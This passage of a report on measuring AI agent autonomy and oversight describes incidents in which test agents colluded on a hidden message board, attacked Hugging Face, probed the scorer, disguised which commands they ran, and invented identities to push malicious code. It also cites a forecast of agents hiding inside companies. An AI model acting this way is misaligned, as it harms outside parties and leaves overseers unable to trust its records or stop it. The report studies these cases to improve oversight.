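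Most agent activity that Anthropic sampled looked fairly safe in this sense. Only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. But 0.8 per cent of the 998,481 calls is about 8,000. Claude also rated each call separately, which can miss the harmful combinations that worry Mitchell and colleagues, since reading an inbox and sending a message may each look routine.

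The damage a monitoring agent could do depends more on its permissions than on what triggers it. If the developer's overnight agent can only read the shop's status, a mistaken conclusion appears only in its report. If it can also restart servers or change prices, the same mistake could close the shop. Both versions would have the same trigger and schedule, and perhaps the same run length.

High scores can also overstate an agent's initiative. The riskiest of Anthropic's example clusters, which involved disguised code for stealing access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that the sample includes security evaluations. If this cluster was one of them, people had asked for the behaviour, and the agent may have been following instructions.

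### The Hugging Face incident

The opposite mismatch occurs when people start every run and the agents then do things nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Roughly 1,200 of the agents made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

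The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents' efforts gained them nothing.

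Measures of who started the activity would have given no warning. OpenAI's staff chose the test and launched the runs, so 100 per cent of the runs count as human-started when traced to their origin. A usage classifier would probably have labelled the runs directive, because each agent received a whole task and no further human messages. Yet OpenAI describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed", and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack although they acknowledged in their reasoning text that it was outside their assigned tasks.

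Run length would have been somewhat more informative. OpenAI found that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning effort drove the incident, and that some pursued riskier strategies as their effort increased. But length alone wouldn't have distinguished an agent attacking Hugging Face from one working for a long time on a legitimate solution.

Some agents also took on goals from one another, which OpenAI lists as one of four patterns behind the incident. One agent coordinated much of the work, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents' records contained work that originated with this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share among agents on the board could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. The records show that a run launched by a human can end up largely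 directed by another agent.

Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task. It paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

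A commenter on Cotra's post doubts that "rogue agency" is the best description. On this view, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information or influencing the scorer helped it do so. That explains much of the behaviour, including the attack itself, and would make the incident mainly a case of out-of-scope actions in pursuit of an assigned goal. It fits less well with agents that helped others at the expense of their own tasks. OpenAI suggests that unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. The helping may therefore have been a learned habit carried into the wrong setting, but even so, nobody had given those agents the goals they were working on.

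The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long records. They let OpenAI redact non-public information, though they say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They studied only agents that had used the message board, so their data can't show how often agents in general behave this way. OpenAI was also running the models with reduced safeguards.

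### AISI's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

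| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI's researchers launched all 122 runs, so knowing who launched a run doesn't help to distinguish the ten that went wrong from the 112 that didn't.

About 8 per cent of runs went wrong, but that isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It didn't explicitly tell the agents to keep away from real targets, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were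 affecting the real world.

The missing instruction matters for measurement because an analyst can count an action as out of scope only by comparing it with what people authorised, and AISI's staff had left part of that unstated. Few people would think that setting a cybersecurity exercise authorises deceiving strangers, but the boundary is less obvious in ordinary work. The developer who asked for correct tax might be pleased or angry to find her old invoices recalculated.

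### When the chance per step changes

Both incidents also undermine the assumption that an out-of-scope action is equally likely at every step. That assumption is most reasonable for routine work repeated under the same conditions, such as a status check every half hour, but it fails when agents get stuck.

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task has no legitimate way to succeed, so the longer it persists, the more of its remaining options are out of scope. AISI likewise thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, although some of its agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

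Suppose the chance of an out-of-scope action in the 1,000-step run is one in a million per step for the first 900 steps. The agent then runs out of permitted approaches, and the chance rises to one in 1,000 per step for the last 100. The expected number of out-of-scope actions is 0.0009 + 0.1, or about 0.1, nearly all of it from the last 100 steps. That is about 100 times the figure for a constant one-in-a-million chance. We can also expect the chance to rise with length because, according to Reid and colleagues, language models tend to lose track of the task over longer contexts.

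One out-of-scope action can also lead to the next. If the 17 out-of-scope actions AISI recorded for Mythos 5 had been independent, they would have been spread over about 14 of the model's 43 runs. They occurred in only nine, and AISI reports that most of the 19 cases came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Dividing 17 by the total number of steps would therefore give an estimate of *p* that is too high for most runs and far too low for an agent that has already acted out of scope.

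Separate runs are also not always independent. More than 50 agents joined OpenAI's message board within a few hours of its first message, and in AISI's test one agent left instructions that later agents found and used. An agent's chance of going out of scope can therefore depend on how many others are running and what they have left behind. The simple calculation gives the same risk for 1,000 agents taking ten steps each as for ten agents taking 1,000 steps each, but in a shared environment the risks may be very different.

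The chance can also change during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards for it. An estimate of *p* from an early version of a model may therefore be far too low for a later one.

### Is being able to intervene enough?

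Anthropic holds that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It therefore advises policymakers to focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and step in, rather than prescribe particular forms of involvement. If Anthropic is right, who started a run matters much less for safety than whether someone could stop it.

Critics of full autonomy want something similar. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable override systems and for enough access to an agent's environment that people can say "no". They cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Someone had to be able to check the computers' result before acting on it, but no one had to approve every calculation.

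AISI's response partly illustrates the principle. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Requiring approval for every action would have been impractical in a test of long autonomous runs, and people who approve actions out of habit catch few problems anyway.

But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so an agent may have been acting against real targets for up to three days before anyone stopped it. AISI was relying on general security monitoring rather than anything built to watch the evaluation as it ran. At OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the alert that led to its discovery came on 19 July. Staff in both organisations could have ended the runs at any time if they had known what was happening.

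Noticing what agents are doing isn't enough if people misjudge it. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In late May, another team had seen an agent using a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the people who led the response to another security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. They accidentally removed it while rebuilding the affected system, and the agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

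The volume of activity makes this judgement harder. Seventy thousand messages and files in about five days is roughly one every six seconds, not counting what each agent did in its own run. A log gives people little ability to stop anything if nobody has time to read it. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

Agents can also interfere with the records of what they did. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases they saw were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, but a human reviewer would read the same records. Most measures of actions, decisions and run lengths depend on such logs too. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents gained access during the same period to 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials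 for its security monitoring sensors.

Cotra expects this problem to become much worse. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and persistent deployment inside an AI company within about six months of her August 2026 post, though she stresses that this is her personal view. Such agents could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer models. She also says the July agents weren't trying hard to hide from people. Her forecast extrapolates from one incident under reduced safeguards, so it is far from established, but if it came true, Anthropic's condition would fail completely.

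The person who needs to intervene may also work outside the organisation running the agent. In AISI's case, a software maintainer outside the institute rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face had no power to end OpenAI's runs. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents meet under shared rules, or on the open internet with no common authority. In each successive setting, the deploying organisation holds fewer of the controls. Both tests began under a single organisation's control, and the agents extended them to the open internet without any person deciding that they should.

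These objections don't refute Anthropic's principle, because it requires that people be in a good position to intervene, and in both incidents they weren't. The objections do weaken the evidence that ordinary deployments meet this condition. Anthropic infers active monitoring from experienced users' higher interruption rate, but interruptions show only that users notice some problems, not how many they miss or whether anyone would have caught an agent whose log looked normal.

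The phrase "when it matters" also assumes that people can tell in time. A small share of actions are irreversible, so people need to intervene before they happen, but the log may contain nothing that identifies them beforehand. AISI concludes that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. It now plans to restrict what agents can reach on the internet during cyber tests and to build monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

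## What measurements would come closer to that kind of initiative?

OpenAI and AISI identified the actions nobody had asked for only afterwards, by going through the agents' records. Measuring this routinely would require information missing from ordinary logs, such as what people authorised, which decisions mattered and when someone noticed a problem. The table lists four candidate measures and the easiest way a company could improve each figure without improving its agents.

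| Measure | Formula or record | Who holds the data | Easiest way to flatter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of each action | Trigger, responsible person, number of agents the instruction passed through | Whoever runs the agents | Let a script authorise work in a person's name |
| Out-of-scope rate | Runs with an out-of-scope action ÷ runs, or out-of-scope actions ÷ actions | Whoever runs the agents, if they know what people authorised | Spell out the limits in tests, or split jobs into shorter runs |
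| Human share of consequential decisions | Consequential decisions that people made ÷ all consequential decisions | The organisation's logs and its staff | Call awkward decisions minor, or count every approval as a decision |
| Detection and stopping time | Time noticed − time of action, and time ended − time noticed | Security and monitoring staff | Count an unread alert as detection |

### A recorded origin for every action

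Suppose the developer's nightly job starts an agent, the agent starts a subagent, and the subagent reissues an old invoice. An origin record would list the trigger (a schedule), the responsible person (the developer) and the number of agents her instruction passed through (two). An analyst with such records could calculate the human-started share under any tracing rule instead of guessing from transcripts.

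*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a protocol for recording who authorised an agent's work. Dalugoda works for Helixar, the company behind it. When a person authorises a task, software creates a digitally signed token containing the person's identity, a plain-language statement of what they want and limits such as whether the agent may use the network. Each agent that takes on part of the work adds a signed entry with its identity, the time and a summary of what it did. Every new signature covers all the earlier entries, so an outsider can't change or remove one undetected. In the first version, though, the organisation that issues the token signs every entry with its own key, so it could rewrite the record.

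The protocol also doesn't check whether an action fits the stated scope, which Dalugoda leaves to other software. The record would show who authorised the run that reissued the invoice, but not whether she wanted it reissued. Tokens also expire after 24 hours by default, so a heartbeat agent that runs permanently needs a new one every day. If a script renews them, the records will show a person authorising the work each morning, even if nobody has looked at it for months.

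An accurate chain of delegation can also miss where a goal came from. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents took assignments from another agent on a message board, but their delegation records would have led back to OpenAI's staff. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) covers two kinds of record. An established web standard for provenance has a relation called "actedOnBehalfOf", and following those links rebuilds the chain of delegation. A newer system records what each step depended on as it happens, which would link an action to the message that prompted it.

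*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) defines autonomy mathematically, with separate scores for how much an agent acts without human approval and how much it starts unsupervised contact with other agents. Both scores are much closer to the safety concern than trigger shares are, but calculating them requires a causal model of all the people and agents involved. Nobody had such a model for the agents on OpenAI's message board.

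Few working systems keep even the simpler records. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production system can establish who authorised the final action after agents have repeatedly delegated to other agents. *AIP* (2026) surveyed existing protocols and found no implemented one that combined delegation chains, policy rules and provenance records across the main ways agents connect. Payment systems are further along. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. This works because a purchase has a definite item and price, whereas an instruction like "fix the tax error" leaves open which changes the person would accept.

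A narrow deployment can avoid much of this difficulty. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that runs chemical samples through an instrument. A person approves each campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples, injection volume and budget. The system attributes every record operation to both the owner and the agent, and the agent can't edit its own history. These limits are specific enough for software to check whether an injection was in scope.

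### Counting out-of-scope actions

An out-of-scope rate can use runs or actions as its denominator. Suppose an agent does 100 runs of 100 actions each and takes ten out-of-scope actions in each of two runs. The rate is 2 per cent per run and 0.2 per cent per action. If the company splits every job into ten shorter runs, and each group of ten out-of-scope actions falls within one short run, the rate per run drops to 0.2 per cent, although the agent has done the same things. An agent that reads files in smaller pieces takes more harmless actions, which lowers the rate per action. A company would have to publish both rates and the average run length to make the figures hard to manipulate this way.

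Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, turned the idea into a test. They count an action if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a location they listed in advance as sensitive. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four coding products they tested deleted the passwords.

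Each scenario contains traps, which are automatic checks for particular forbidden actions, and a run counts as overeager if it sets off at least one. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. They recorded activity through two channels, because an agent's built-in file tools bypass the command line. The full set has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs.

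The most important result for measurement is that the wording of the request affected how often Claude Code went out of scope. It never did so when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but it did in 17.1 per cent of runs when the researchers removed only that statement. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so a developer could report a perfect score by testing with instructions that few people would write.

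The product mattered at least as much as the model. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on which product ran it, so a single rate for the model would mean little. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates, from 0.2 to 4.5 per cent.

These rates aren't estimates for ordinary work, because every scenario contains a temptation and the tests ran with permission checks switched off. The scenarios also detect only actions the researchers thought to forbid. An agent that invented an entirely new project, which is close to the behaviour that worries people most, could pass them all.

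Judging scope without traps requires someone to interpret the instructions, and reasonable people disagree about what a request implied. When Qu and colleagues had 50 runs labelled again, Cohen's kappa was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of those runs were overeager, that means about seven disagreements.

Disagreements of this size matter far more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of runs go out of scope, and a labeller catches all of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The measured rate would be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6 per cent, and five out of six flagged runs would be false alarms. A company that wanted a lower figure could tell its labeller to give agents the benefit of the doubt.

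### Counting only the decisions that matter

Most agent steps are routine, so counting all of them makes the human share look tiny. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of AI systems for chemistry research, propose a ratio that leaves the routine steps out:

*R* = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential workflow decisions

A mandatory gate is an intervention the normal workflow can't continue without, such as a required check before an instrument starts. Monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and setting the initial constraints don't count. Li and colleagues suggest reporting the ratio alongside their four levels of scientific autonomy, but give no measured values. They also recommend recording permitted tools, approval gates, stopping conditions and human overrides, and reporting blocked actions and budget violations.

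If only decisions that affect what customers pay are consequential, the original bug fix has three: fixing the tax error, correcting all three places and leaving the old invoices alone. The developer settled two of them, or 67 per cent, compared with two of all eight decisions, or 25 per cent. The ratio of mandatory gates is either one in three or zero, because her opening request doesn't count and her "no" counts only if the agent was required to ask.

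It is useful for measuring how much a workflow depends on people, but it doesn't measure how much they direct it. Someone who watches every step and intervenes whenever she disagrees would score zero because none of her interventions is mandatory, while someone who clicks through 50 required approvals without reading them would score highly.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a better way to find out who contributed what in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One of their 14 metrics for the automation of AI research is a survey of staff about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run. Staff would report whether an AI system generated the options people chose from, made a recommendation they adopted without significant changes, or raised a concern that changed the decision. They would also describe their oversight. Their answers would separate proposing from approving,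 which Anthropic's classifier of Claude Code decisions has to merge. But the answers are subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations.

Someone must also choose which decisions count, preferably before seeing the results. Another of the 14 metrics lists the actions that AI systems may take and the human review each requires. This list could provide a fixed set of consequential actions to track, although actual practice may be looser than the written rules.

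Token counts are a poor measure of this kind of initiative. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text its researchers' coding agents produced, but a recommendation to stop one project and scale up another might take only two sentences.

*MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials research, separates one-time interventions, such as teaching the agent a rule that it then reuses, from those that every run needs. Suppose people make 12 one-time corrections during the first research campaign and also steer every campaign three times. The first campaign has 15 interventions, but the average over ten campaigns is 4.2. The three recurring interventions are a better measure of continuing human direction. However, a company could make its agent look more independent by classifying recurring corrections as set-up. Later counts would also leave out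 a reused rule, even though it is still a human decision.

### Timing detection and stopping

For each unwanted action, an organisation could record how long people took to notice it and how long they took to stop it. In AISI's incident, people took up to three days to notice the activity and less than an hour to stop it, so stopping it faster would have made almost no difference.

Detection time depends on what counts as noticing. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff received an alert about the message board but let the evaluation continue. If an automated alert counts as detection, the detection time for the unauthorised messaging is short and doesn't reflect the staff's misjudgement. It would be better to measure the time until someone with the power to intervene recognises what is happening.

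The measurement also needs to define when the activity ends. The stop control on the laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* cancels the agent's current turn but doesn't interrupt an injection the instrument has already started. Timing should continue until the effects end. For an email already sent to a customer, only the detection time is meaningful.

Average detection times also leave out unwanted actions that nobody has found. Suppose a company detects ten unwanted actions after an hour each, and a new audit then finds one that went unnoticed for 90 days. The average rises from one hour to about 197 hours, even though monitoring has improved. This gives a company that wants good figures a reason not to look for actions it has missed.

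Planted cases would reduce that problem. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage work in a controlled copy of a company's research environment and recording how often the oversight system catches it. If the oversight system catches 60 per cent of the planted cases and 12 real ones, the real total would be about 20, assuming the real ones are equally easy to spot. Since real agents may hide their actions in ways that testers didn't anticipate, 20 would probably be too low.

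Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people find defects in AI-generated work during review, after review but before release, or after release. They would break the results down by severity and type of review. They rate this the most laborious of their oversight metrics for companies, because someone has to mark which work AI systems produced and track it afterwards.

### Why 300 clean runs are not enough

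Finding no out-of-scope action in a test shows less than it appears to. If the true rate per run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which that chance is 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 300 runs, this is about 1 per cent. A company whose agents did 10,000 runs a day could then have as many as 100 out-of-scope runs a day, even though the test found none.

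| Runs in the test | Runs out of scope | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 | 6.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

The first row applies to AISI's incident, in which five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs between them. That is about nine runs per model, too few to rule out a 28 per cent rate of unsanctioned actions for any one of them.

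Comparing versions takes even more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the out-of-scope rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a tester would need about 4,700 runs of each version. If the labeller catches only half of the out-of-scope runs, finding none in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of 2 per cent. Repeating one scenario 300 times also gives little information about other scenarios.

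Real deployments have far more runs than any test, but their operators don't know the right answer for each run. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, published by the research organisation GovAI, instead scores the code that connects a model to its tools, without running the agent. It rates how much impact the agent could have and how much oversight the code provides. This method doesn't need a large sample or users' conversations, but it describes what an agent can do, not how often it oversteps.

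### What companies can see and what the law would add

Model providers handle the most traffic, but they can't reliably group API requests into runs. Their customers know what triggered a run and which person was responsible, but not always how the model reached a decision. Combining their information would require customers to send a run identifier with each request. Anthropic calls for cross-industry research on linking requests while preserving privacy.

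Privacy rules affect rare behaviour most. Anthropic's analysis of tool calls automatically drops any group of actions that involves too few calls or customers, so something that only one customer's agent did would not appear in the results. Origin records also raise privacy concerns because they may name the person who gave the instruction. Dalugoda recommends replacing names with codes. Deleting the person's details would invalidate the record's original signature, so an outside auditor could read the record but couldn't verify it.

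The EU's AI Act will require some of the necessary logging. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and halt them with a stop button or similar procedure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

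Authorities will be able to request the logs, but neither article requires companies to publish any rates. Article 12 doesn't generally require a log to identify who started an action. Its most specific rules cover remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified a match. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system but no record of how quickly anyone used it. An agent that repairs an online shop's tax code would normally not be high-risk, so neither article would apply. *Mandato* (2026) proposes signed authorisations and tamper-evident records that would fit European record-keeping duties, but it includes only a plan for evaluating them, with no results.

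Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry, and suggest starting with AI use in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subverted research. Confidentiality would make companies more willing to report but make the figures harder for outsiders to check. They acknowledge that companies might understate automation to avoid regulation, and suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results. They also point to a California law that requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including models that circumvent oversight. This requirement doesn't cover how often anything goes wrong.

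The developers' commitments are mostly about automation. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI systems that improve themselves, and plans to keep publishing its own measurements regardless. Anthropic plans to extend its study of agent autonomy and update its index of AI-led research. None of these commitments covers out-of-scope rates or detection times. AISI published counts of unsanctioned actions after its incident, but the changes it announced concern containment and monitoring and don't include regular statistics.

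Anthropic has published the closest figure to an out-of-scope rate per action. Its monitor blocked one operation per 47,000 agent decisions, or over 21,000 operations in August 2026. This rate includes any harmless operations the monitor blocked by mistake and excludes any unwanted ones it missed.
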